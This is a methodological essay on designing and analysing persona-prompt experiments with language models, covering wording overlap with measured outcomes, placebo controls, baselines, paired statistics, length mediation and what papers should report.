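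A persona prompt can give away the measured behaviour even when it differs from the control by a single word. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model divide $100 with another player. The plain system prompt calls the model "a decision maker", and two variants call it "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". Nothing else changes, so any systematic difference in gifts comes from the added word. But "generous" nearly describes the measured behaviour, so these prompts can produce large and small gifts without showing that a broader personality trait affects giving.

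Naming the behaviour doesn't specify how much of it to show, though. In Ou and colleagues' trust games, Claude sent 20% of its points as a selfish player in the single-round version and 66% in the repeated version. A selfish sender may have good reason to send more in the repeated version, because the other player can reward it later. The model still has to infer what selfishness implies, so an experimenter can't calculate how much of the result is due to obedience by assuming that an obedient model would give everything or nothing.

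### Overlap depends on what the experiment measures

The same description can overlap with one outcome and not with another. Han and colleagues measured sycophancy using personas such as "I'm agreeable, cooperative, empathetic" and varied the keywords, for example by replacing "cooperative" with "supportive". In everyday English, an agreeable person is someone who readily agrees, so the trait's name overlaps with sycophancy even when the other keywords change. The personas barely changed sycophancy, though. Since the overlap would normally increase it, obedience to these words is unlikely to explain the weak result.

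Some traits include the measured behaviour by definition. In the dictator game that Yeh and colleagues ran, honesty-humility was the trait that correlated most strongly with gifts. It covers fairness and a lack of greed, so anyone who describes it faithfully will probably mention money or taking advantage of people. That wording could partly explain why honesty-humility correlated more strongly with gifts than agreeableness, which in the same six-factor model is mostly about patience and forgiveness. It wouldn't explain the same pattern in people, because they play without first reading an instruction to be fair.

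Big Five agreeableness can partly overlap with the measured behaviour. One widely used questionnaire divides it into trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. If the experiment measures how much a model gives, the persona description has to leave out altruism. The experiment then tests only whether the rest of agreeableness makes the model give more, but a positive result is more informative because the prompt hasn't already described the persona as generous.

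### Cleaning the description

The experimenter starts by listing the words for the measured behaviour and its opposite. For the $100 game, these include "give", "share", "split", "donate", "keep", "generous", "selfish", "greedy" and "fair", as well as "money" and "dollars". Paraphrases need a separate search, because a sentence like "You put other people first" contains none of the listed words but still tells the model what to do with the money.

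Screening a persona description against a word list keeps out the measured behaviour only if the list covers the words that describe it. An early risk-seeking persona from Ren and colleagues "will gamble even when the safe choice is clearly wiser". They later screened out superlatives and words for magnitude, and used a clause about favouring uncertain outcomes with possible gains over predictable but limited results. The new clause is milder but still describes choosing risky options, so in an investment task it describes the measured behaviour much as the old one did. In a task about choosing wallpaper, neither clause names the behaviour.

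After deleting the overlapping words, the experimenter has to describe the trait in some other way. One option is to use facets that don't involve the outcome, such as patience. Another is to use situations far from the task. These are three versions of the agreeable persona, each with 32 words:

| Version | System prompt | What overlaps with giving |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | You are a very agreeable person. You are generous and cooperative with people, you share what you have, and you put their needs before your own. Stay in character when you answer. | Almost the whole second sentence |
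| Partly cleaned | You are a very agreeable person. You are kind and considerate with people, you like to see them happy, and you worry when they go without. Stay in character when you answer. | No listed word, but a coworker who gets nothing has to "go without" |
| Cleaned | You are a very agreeable person. You are warm and patient with people, you trust them easily, and you forgive them quickly when they annoy you. Stay in character when you answer. | No word or paraphrase for giving |

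The cleaned version is the persona from the earlier examples. A version built from distant situations could replace its second sentence with "You wait calmly in slow queues, you laugh off small insults, and you rarely raise your voice in an argument." The persona would still be 32 words long, but it would leave out trust and warmth, so it would cover less of the trait.

### Can raters guess what the experiment measures?

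Raters who don't know which behaviour the experiment measures can check whether the trait persona hints at it, just as they check a placebo for trait cues. They read only the persona and guess which behaviour it is meant to change. It helps to give them a list of, say, eight behaviours that could all depend on agreeableness, such as dividing money, conceding in a negotiation or criticising a friend's work. Random guessing would then be right 12.5% of the time.

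With 40 raters, chance would produce five correct guesses on average. If 34 of them picked dividing money for the overlapping version, 18 for the partly cleaned one and 6 for the cleaned one, only the cleaned version would be close to chance. (These counts are invented, as are the gifts and scores below.) Researchers should also give the same guessing task to the model under test.

Asking raters how much the character would give is a different question. They will probably expect a large gift from any agreeable character, even if the description never mentions giving, because they expect agreeable people to be generous. A model may make the same inference, and that inference is part of the trait effect, so removing every reason to expect a larger gift would also remove the trait.

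Human ratings of neutrality are rare in this literature, but *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of why models give false answers to questions they can answer correctly, includes some. Four graduate students rated prompts from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very strongly pushing towards an answer). Each student saw 12 factual questions with three kinds of prompt: an ordinary request for help, a persona meant to be neutral, and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training).

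| Prompt | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | 2.33 | 1.18 |
| Ordinary request for help | 2.56 | 1.13 |
| Jailbreak | 3.60 | 1.16 |

The raters clearly distinguished the ordinary requests from the jailbreaks. They didn't rate the personas significantly differently from the ordinary requests, which is mildly encouraging for anyone writing a placebo persona. But the difference was 0.23, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.7 if the 48 ratings of each kind are treated as independent. Neither kind of prompt scored close to 1, and even the requests meant to be neutral fell between "mostly neutral" and "slightly non-neutral".

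Simhi and colleagues also told raters to ignore the content of the factual question and judge only how the prompt was phrased, whereas a persona experiment needs personas that are neutral for its task. One of their neutral personas, a political analyst who specialises in El Salvador, may be neutrally phrased but wouldn't be neutral for a question about Salvadoran politics. Likewise, "you share what you have" sounds no more pushy than "you trust them easily", and one of them is an instruction only because of the task. A general neutrality rating can detect pushy language, but the guessing test is better at finding overlap with the measured behaviour.

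### Traits with invented names

Ren and colleagues tested prompts that leave out the trait's name. Their wider experiments change a simulated user's attitude to risk and measure whether unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case, change too. For the wording tests, they invented a trait called DAX-7. In the prompt, they listed past choices by "DAX-7-high" users, such as taking variable investments over predictable ones with similar expected value, and instructed the model to simulate such a user.

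They compared this with other descriptions in five open-weight models, using 18 choices about risk and 94 about style. The figures are average changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other, relative to a prompt with no stated preferences. Positive figures mean the model became more likely to choose the riskier or more eye-catching option.

| Description | Risk choices | Style choices |
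|---|---|---|
| The user is "risk-seeking" | 15.48 | 9.06 |
| Paraphrase without the trait word | 15.71 | 8.17 |
| Invented name, taught by examples | 17.50 | 9.13 |
| Invented name, with a scope limited to risk | 9.38 | 1.32 |
| Arbitrary code | 1.64 | 1.59 |

The invented name had about as much effect as the ordinary label, so the models didn't need the word "risk-seeking". In the risk column, the models may have been obeying the prompt, because the examples still describe risky choices. The style column is more informative because the examples say nothing about wallpaper or fonts. Only two of the 94 style questions shared even a function word with the examples, although about ten questions on travel planning were arguably close in subject. Models can therefore apply a described tendency to behaviour that the prompt never mentions, and a cleaned persona relies on this.

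This also shows a weakness of cleaned personas. Ren and colleagues count the change in style as leakage, because they don't consider a taste for eye-catching wallpaper to be part of being risk-seeking. If a patient, forgiving character gives more money, the model might likewise be following a loose association between pleasant people and large gifts. A negative control outcome, such as phone-case colour, would help detect this.

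The scoped version states that DAX-7 applies only to choices about uncertainty and possible losses, and that it has no known implication for style. This version greatly reduced the leakage but still had a sizeable effect on risk. It also omitted the examples, so the scope statement may not account for all of the reduction. The text doesn't specify whether DAX-7-high users seek or avoid risks. The models still made riskier choices, perhaps because they interpreted "high" as a greater appetite for risk.

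In a separate replication with GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Ren and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the definition of an invented trait and adding the scope statement to it. Leakage fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2, on a scale where shifts can range from −2 to 2.

Scoping is still a poor solution for the $100 game. A sentence saying that the character's agreeableness has no bearing on money would name the outcome, and a model that followed it would show no trait effect even if it otherwise associated agreeableness with giving.

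### Codes that were meant to mean nothing

An arbitrary code is an imperfect placebo for an invented trait because the code itself can change a model's choices. In the tests on open-weight models, the prompt said that the code, ZIV-4, only identified a subgroup in a dataset and had no behavioural meaning. It still shifted style choices by 1.59 in log-odds, enough to raise the probability of choosing the eye-catching option from 50% to about 83%.

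That is small compared with the 9.13 for the invented trait, but slightly larger than the leakage under the scoped name. Ren and colleagues call ZIV-4 a low-activation control, meaning it also had little effect on the risk choices. ZIV-4 can show how much a label with no stated meaning changes the answers, but it isn't a good match for a persona that gives the model something to act on.

A different code, used in the replication with the three other models, worked less well as a baseline. It was defined as a preference for options with shorter names that come earlier in a list. Ren and colleagues had set −0.10 to 0.10 as the range for a negligible shift, but this code shifted answers by −0.80 (interval −0.86 to −0.73), towards the plain, default end of the scale. The invented risk trait shifted them by 0.89 in the opposite direction, so measuring it against this code would have nearly doubled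 its apparent effect.

The listing rule has nothing to do with risk or style, but it tells the model how to choose between options. If the plain end of each scale came first, following the rule would produce plain answers. This is only a guess at the cause, but if it is right, using the rule was the same mistake as putting "generous" in the agreeable persona. A control's definition can also name the measured behaviour, so it needs the same check for overlap. In the $100 game, for example, a code for people who prefer small numbers would be a poor placebo because it could directly influence the amount the model chooses.

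### When the cleaned persona has a smaller effect

Cleaning a persona may weaken the trait as well as remove the instruction. Suppose the model gives $35 under the placebo, $62 under the overlapping persona and $48 under the cleaned persona. Cleaning has reduced the effect from $27 to $13. The missing $14 may have been obedience to words about giving, or "warm and patient" may make the model portray a less agreeable character than "generous and cooperative" does. We can't tell which explanation is right from the gifts alone.

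Removing a trait's name from a persona needn't weaken the persona much. In tests on open-weight models, Ren and colleagues found that a paraphrase of "risk-seeking" affected risk choices about as much as the term itself, and the effect on style choices was only about 10% smaller. But the paraphrase still describes accepting a chance of loss for a larger possible gain. Removing a label is easier than removing the description of the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much weaker the agreeable persona would be without its words about giving.

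A separate measure of agreeableness can help show whether the cleaned wording weakened the trait or only stopped naming the measured behaviour. It should involve a behaviour that neither persona names, because a questionnaire about generosity would favour the overlapping version and one about patience would favour the cleaned version. For example, each character could comment on a friend's bad poem, and raters who don't know which persona produced the comment could score its tact from 1 to 7. If the placebo scores 4.0 and both agreeable personas score 5.5, the cleaned wording hasn't produced a noticeably weaker trait, and the missing $14 probably came from naming the behaviour. This only works if the scores aren't at the top of the scale.

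If the cleaned persona scores only 4.7, its effects on tact and gifts are both about half those of the overlapping persona, as a weaker induction would produce. The experimenter can strengthen the cleaned text, for example by changing "very" to "extremely" or adding another sentence about patience, until the tact scores match, and then run the game again. If the gift rises to about $62, the original cleaned wording was too weak. If it stays near $48 despite the matching tact scores, obedience is the better explanation for the difference.

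Another test separates the word's effect from the trait's by adding "generous" to a disagreeable persona, since a character can be cold, impatient and quick to take offence and still be generous. If the word raises that character's gift by about as much as it raises the agreeable character's, the word has an effect of its own. The odd combination could make the model behave unusually, so this test works better as a supplement to the tact test than as a replacement.

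As with placebos, both tests need several wordings of each persona, because small edits unrelated to overlap can change an effect. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares the advice models give when assigned the persona of a native speaker of a language with the advice they generate in that language. It tests a plain version of the persona, one adding that the speaker grew up using the language, and one adding that they currently use it. Across 100 questions, 12 languages and two models, the main differences kept the same direction in all three versions, but their size and statistical significance varied.

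Sometimes the measured behaviour is too close to the trait to leave out of the description. In an experiment on conformity, for instance, it is hard to describe a disagreeable person without suggesting that they are comfortable disagreeing with others. The experimenter can still report how the description affects the model's answers, as long as the paper doesn't present the result as an effect of low agreeableness.

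## How the baseline changes the estimate

A persona can describe a model as it already is. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a Big Five questionnaire 20 times each. They averaged each model's scores and put them into its prompt as a personality profile. All three models became more cooperative towards at least some opponents, though stating the scores should have changed nothing if they already described how the model plays. An experimenter who compared an extreme persona with no prompt would have counted that rise as an effect of the trait.

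### A model told its own personality

The models played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 points and the other gets nothing. Each model played 100 ten-round games against each of five programmed opponents. One always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the model's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the model defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

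The baseline prompt contained only the rules. The profile condition added the model's measured scores, a sentence describing each one, and an instruction to make choices that feel authentic to that personality. Ten further conditions set one trait to 1 or 5 and left the other four at their measured values. Because these prompts have the same layout and instructions as the measured profile, it is a much closer control for them than the bare rules are:

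Y(agreeableness 5) − Y(no profile) = [Y(own profile) − Y(no profile)] + [Y(agreeableness 5) − Y(own profile)]

The first bracket is the effect of stating a profile, and the second is the effect of raising agreeableness. The same split applies to agreeableness 1.

| Model | Own profile compared with no profile | Agreeableness 1 | Agreeableness 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Much more cooperation with the defector and the random player, little change with the others | Lowest of the trait settings against every opponent | About the same as the other trait settings |
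| GPT-4o | More cooperation with the defector, and a larger rise with the random player | 0% cooperation with every opponent | Highest of the trait settings against the defector and the random player |
| GPT-5 | Nearly 100% with the three cooperative opponents, a small rise with the random player, little change with the defector | 0% cooperation with every opponent | More cooperation, but a smaller rise than GPT-4o's with the defector and the random player |

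Against tit-for-tat, GPT-5 without a profile often cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, a cooperation rate of roughly 90%. With its own profile, it cooperated close to 100% of the time. Stating the profile therefore added at most about 10 percentage points, while lowering agreeableness to 1 removed about 100. Raising agreeableness to 5 could add almost nothing, because the rate was already near 100%.

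Defecting in the last round against tit-for-tat earns 32 points in total instead of 30. The rules included an instruction to collect as many points as possible, and the profile prompt added one to act in character. Some of the extra cooperation may come from the instruction to act in character rather than from anything in the profile.

The profile also isn't a placebo for agreeableness. All three models scored between 4.24 and 4.27 out of 5 on that trait. The prompt described these scores as "generally cooperative and trusting", and one of the game's two moves is called "Cooperate". Sakai and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the high agreeableness score, which is plausible, but having a profile could also explain it. A profile that listed only the other four traits would help separate the two explanations.

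The measured profile is also much closer to the high end of agreeableness than to the low end. Raising the score to 5 only changes "generally cooperative" to "highly cooperative", while lowering it to 1 makes the character competitive, sceptical and confrontational. The weak effect of high agreeableness in GPT-3.5-turbo therefore isn't good evidence that the model resists becoming more agreeable.

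One of the ten settings, openness at 5, nearly repeats the control. The models scored 4.58 to 4.69 for openness, and the prompt uses the same sentence for every score from 4.5 to 5, so this setting changed the numbers in the prompt but not the words describing the trait. Any difference in cooperation between this setting and the measured profile suggests how much the rates move when the prompt barely changes.

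### When both poles move the same way

Two opposite personas can differ from the baseline in the same direction. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for every Big Five trait on two of six benchmarks. The researchers tested a high and a low setting of each trait, plus the unsteered model. They changed personality without a prompt, by finding the neurons that respond differently to high-trait and low-trait text and boosting or suppressing them while the model answered.

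The table gives the effects in points of accuracy, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark and trait | High − baseline | Low − baseline | High − low |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, openness | +10.9 to +15.1 | +10.9 to +15.1 | −4.2 to +4.2 |
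| IFEval, extraversion | +10.9 to +15.1 | +10.9 to +15.1 | −4.2 to +4.2 |
| BBH, extraversion | Below 0 | −39.5 | Less than +39.5 |

The IFEval entries are ranges because all ten settings fell between +10.9 and +15.1, so high and low can differ by at most 4.2 points in either direction. An experimenter who tested only high openness would have found a gain of at least 10.9 points and might have credited it to curiosity, but low openness also gave at least 10.9 points. The gain the two poles share can't come from the direction of the trait, and it is at least two and a half times as large as the difference between them.

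The difference between the high and low settings can mislead in the opposite way when an experimenter reports it alone. Across all the benchmarks, the average gap was +11.17 points for openness, +10.42 for extraversion, +6.50 for agreeableness, +5.82 for conscientiousness and −1.86 for neuroticism. On BBH, however, all ten settings reduced accuracy in all four models, so a positive gap there means only that the high setting reduced it less, not that it made the model more capable. For Llama-3-8B, the best single setting on BBH and on two other benchmarks exactly matched the accuracy of the unsteered model, which implies that none of the ten personalities improved on it.

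In a prompt experiment, a shift shared by both poles would suggest a persona-presence effect. This experiment uses no persona text, so the more likely cause is the steering itself, since pushing hundreds of neurons away from their usual values could affect reasoning whatever they represent. Chen and colleagues argue that any deviation must come from the induced persona because both conditions had identical inputs and settings. Those matched conditions show that the intervention caused the deviation, but not that the trait did. Pushing randomly chosen neurons by the same amount would be the counterpart of a placebo persona.

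A problem with the baseline run would also produce ten gains at once, because all ten use the same baseline. There is a small reason to check this baseline, because without steering, Qwen2.5-14B beat Qwen2.5-7B on five of the six benchmarks but scored lower on IFEval (41.40% against 44.55%).

Persona prompts have had the opposite effect on the same kind of test. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, eight models answered requests from real chat logs, with and without a role such as "as a data scientist". Adding the role lowered the share of responses that met all the checkable instructions by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. The two papers differ in their models, tasks and methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that personas help or harm instruction-following.

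Chen and colleagues also tested a method that picks personas for each question. It finds a similar earlier question and recommends every persona that answered it correctly, then counts a success if at least one of them answers the new question correctly. On a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, this method scored 78.67%, compared with 54.10% for the best single setting. But it may have had up to ten attempts at a question, while the single setting had one. A randomly chosen set of personas of the same size would be a fairer baseline.

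### Two findings that reversed

Removing personas can change which of two products looks better. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used simulated clients to test an accounting firm's engagement letter, the contract a client signs before the work starts. GPT-5.6-Sol played 400 clients who varied in economic motives and trust. Each client read four versions of the letter: the original, one with new payment terms, one with a higher cap on the firm's liability, and one with both changes. Clients counted as accepting a letter if they signed it or asked for only minor changes.

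With personas, the letter with both changes was accepted 17.25 percentage points more often than the letter with only the liability change, but without personas it was accepted 15.50 points less often. The difference between the two results is 32.75 points (95% interval 25.00 to 40.50), so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

| Letter | Accepted with personas | Accepted without personas | Difference |
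|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25% | 0% | +0.25 |
| Liability change only | 11.50% | 46.25% | −34.75 |
| Both changes | 28.75% | 30.75% | −2.00 |

The separate means make the reversal easier to understand. Personas hardly affected acceptance of the letter with both changes, but they cut acceptance of the liability-only letter by about three quarters. Comparing only the original letter with the one containing both changes would have shown a gain of 28.50 points with personas and 30.75 without, suggesting that personas made almost no difference.

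Zhu and colleagues warn that the software assembled the prompts differently in the two conditions, so they can't attribute the reversal to the personas alone. A persona effect measured on a whole population also depends on which personas are in it. The 400 clients formed an even grid of motives and trust levels rather than a sample of real clients. None of the 100 most hostile clients accepted the letter with both changes, while about 38% of the other 300 did.

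In another of their studies, omitting the personas changed the sizes of effects but not their direction. A music service wanted to know whether its opening message should ask how users feel or emphasise science. Asking about feelings raised trust by 0.252 points on a seven-point scale with personas, but by only 0.035 without them. It raised the intention to start by 0.272 with personas and by 0.351 without them.

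A single sentence reversed the other finding. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) tried to reproduce a survey of 829 Black American adults who had each rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. In the survey, both people who trusted the healthcare system and people who distrusted it responded less favourably than neutral people to an advertisement about blood pressure, relative to one about contributing to science. Across the two levels of trust and three outcomes, all six interaction effects were negative.

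Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the advertisements as 6,632 simulated people. Five of the six effects had the same sign as in the survey when the persona stated only the person's background and level of trust, but none did when the persona also included one neutral sentence about the advertisement's theme.

Guessing would match three of the six signs on average. If the signs were independent coin flips, at least five would match about 11% of the time and none would match about 1.6% of the time. But the six effects share comparison groups, so their signs tend to move together, which makes extreme counts more common. Five matches out of six were therefore weak evidence for the simulation even before the extra sentence overturned that result.

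The signs were probably easy to reverse because the effects were small. An interaction is a difference between differences. With R for the mean rating, the one for distrust is:

[R(blood pressure, distrust) − R(blood pressure, neutral)] − [R(science, distrust) − R(science, neutral)]

Harry and Feng report that, without the extra sentence, ratings of appeal were close to 2 for distrustful people, 3 for neutral people and 4 for trusting people, whatever the advertisement. With ratings of exactly 2 and 3, the interaction would be (2 − 3) − (2 − 3) = 0. If distrustful people gave the science advertisement 2.04, the interaction would be −0.04, and if they gave it 1.96, it would be +0.04. Counting matching signs would score these two results as a success and a failure, although both are practically zero. Reporting the estimate with its interval would be more informative.

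The baseline used in the statistical analysis also affects the results. All six effects are measured against the science advertisement, so anything unusual about its ratings shifts all of them. When Harry and Feng used the pooled themes as the reference instead, the simplest persona's count fell from five to two or three. The count for one version of their own alternative, in which the situation determines which identity the model acts out, rose from one to three. With the same simulated ratings, the simplest persona did much better than this alternative when the science advertisement was the reference, but no better when the pooled themes were.

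### Analysing paired results

Running the same items in every condition gives more precise contrasts. An item here is whatever the model responds to, such as a benchmark question or a version of the $100 game with a different coworker or sum. Some items draw large gifts under any persona, and subtracting the two conditions within each item removes that variation. If both conditions have a standard deviation of σ across n items and the correlation between them is r, the standard error of the mean difference is:

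SE = σ√(2(1 − r)/n)

Suppose the results from 200 versions of the game have a standard deviation of $12 in both conditions. If the correlation between conditions is 0.8, the standard error of the mean difference is about $0.54. An analysis that ignored the pairing would give $1.20.

The engagement letters are a real example, with the clients as the items and the letters as the conditions. When Claude Opus 5 played the same 400 clients, acceptance rose from 11.50% for the original letter to 20.75% for the letter with both changes. Zhu and colleagues give a paired 95% interval of 6.40 to 12.10 points for this gain. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would widen it to about 4.2 to 14.3 points. The paired interval is narrower because, judging by its width, 37 clients switched to accepting and none switched to refusing.

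An experimenter can use the bootstrap, which resamples the items, to get an interval without assuming a particular distribution. For 200 items, a program draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the contrast. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Whenever the program draws an item, it has to take that item's results from every condition to keep them paired. Using the same draws for all contrasts also means the parts of a decomposition still add up to the total in each resample.

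Repeated runs of one item aren't independent evidence, and neither are repeated runs of one placebo, so the unit of resampling should be the item, or the whole group where items come in groups. Zhu and colleagues, for example, simulated a workplace survey of 114 workers in eight teams and resampled complete teams.

An interval can also be narrow because a model's answers cluster at the ends of the scale. In that survey, workers in supportive workplaces gave answers 3.85 points more favourable than workers in strained ones, with an interval from 3.84 to 3.87. The largest possible difference on the 1-to-5 scale was 4. The estimate is precise mainly because nearly every simulated worker moved from one end of the scale to the other, which real teams would be unlikely to do.

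Pairing has limits in longer conversations. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, both conditions started with the same task, but a simulated user wrote the later messages in response to the model's replies, so the two conversations could be about different things from the second turn onwards. The first turn is the cleanest test of the persona because later results also reflect how the persona had already changed the conversation.

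Each model needs its own estimate, for much the same reason as each pole of a trait. In that paper, assigning a role raised a score for expert depth by an average of 12.0 percentage points across eight models. The four Qwen3.5 models gained an average of 19.3 points, while the other four gained 4.8, and one of those, Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost 0.2. The overall average describes neither group and depends mostly on how many Qwen models were tested. Instruction-following got worse in every model, so averaging is less misleading there.

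An experiment that separately estimates the effect of each pole of five traits in eight models has 80 estimates. If no persona had any effect, about four of these would still be significant at the 5% level by chance, so the experimenter should say in advance which estimates matter most or correct for the number of tests.

### Response length is part of the effect

Response length is a mediator rather than a confound, so controlling for it removes part of the persona's effect. For example, a model playing a cardiologist may write more than a model with no role, and the longer answer may contain more expertise because there is more room for it.

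*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* reports results with and without control for length. The figures are gains in score, on a scale of 1 to 5, from adding a role in the Qwen models, whose answers lengthened the most. The middle column includes only pairs in which the response with a role was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the one without. The last column comes from a regression that adjusts for the difference in length.

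| Score | All pairs | Similar length | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Completeness of procedures | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Correctness for the field | +0.373 | +0.305 | +0.126 |
| Avoiding unsupported details | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

The unadjusted gain in expert depth measures what users get when they add a role to a request, including the extra depth that comes with a longer response. The adjusted gain is closer to what a researcher needs to tell whether the role does anything besides make the model write more. It is only 37% of the total, so a paper that reported it as "the effect of the persona" would badly understate what users get.

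The loss for unsupported details nearly disappears after adjustment, but roles still carry a risk of invented facts. The paper's interpretation is that a role leads a model to elaborate, which gives it more chances to add unsupported statistics, citations or names. A reader who relies on a made-up citation is still misled, even if a shorter answer would have left it out.

Neither way of controlling for length gives a clean estimate of the remaining effect. Matching pairs by length leaves out the tasks where the role changed the response most, and it probably overrepresents tasks that required a set number of words or sentences. Regression keeps all the pairs, but a role might make answers both longer and deeper on topics where the model has extensive knowledge. The regression would then attribute to length some depth that came from that knowledge.

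Adjustment made almost no difference for instruction-following. A role multiplied the odds of meeting an instruction by 0.124 before adjustment and by 0.127 after it. If a model met an instruction 90% of the time without a role, either multiplier would lower that rate to about 53%. The mediator analysis makes it much less likely that the drop occurs simply because longer answers break more rules.

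In the $100 game, the model replies with only a number, so response length can't mediate the persona's effect. It could if the experimenter asked for reasons first. An agreeable character might write more about the coworker's feelings and then give more money, and adjusting for reasoning length would remove some of the effect of agreeableness. Refusals, tone and the number of steps an agent takes raise the same issue, because the persona can affect them too. An experimenter can analyse them, but should report the unadjusted contrast first and explain what the adjusted one leaves out.

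### What to report

Even a well-designed experiment is hard to judge if the paper gives only one difference per persona. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, quotes the journal version of the prisoner's dilemma paper as concluding that the models "did not exhibit clearly exploitative behavior", even with altered personalities. The preprint reports 0% cooperation for GPT-4o and GPT-5 at the lowest level of agreeableness, including against the opponent who always cooperates. Ten defections against that opponent earn the model 50 points and leave the opponent with none, which seems fairly exploitative. Readers need the separate results to judge the journal version's conclusion.

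A paper, or its appendix, should include:

- Every prompt verbatim, including the baseline, any text the software adds and any difference in how it assembles the prompts. Readers can tell that "cooperative" appears in the prisoner's dilemma profile only because Sakai and colleagues printed it.
- The number of tokens in each prompt, counted with each model's own tokenizer, and the average response length in each condition.
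- The mean of every condition for each model, along with the number of valid answers and refusals. The means for the engagement letters reveal that one letter caused almost the whole reversal.
- Each contrast with its interval, the unit of resampling and the reference category. For a trait, this means high minus control, low minus control and high minus low.
- The exact model versions and settings, and the number of items, runs and models behind each figure. Chen and colleagues list eight models and six benchmarks, which would make 48 combinations, but their percentages for how consistently each trait's gap kept its direction fit a total of 42.
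- Which contrasts and adjustments the experimenter chose before seeing the results, and which came later.
- The result for each item in each condition, so that readers can calculate a contrast the paper left out.
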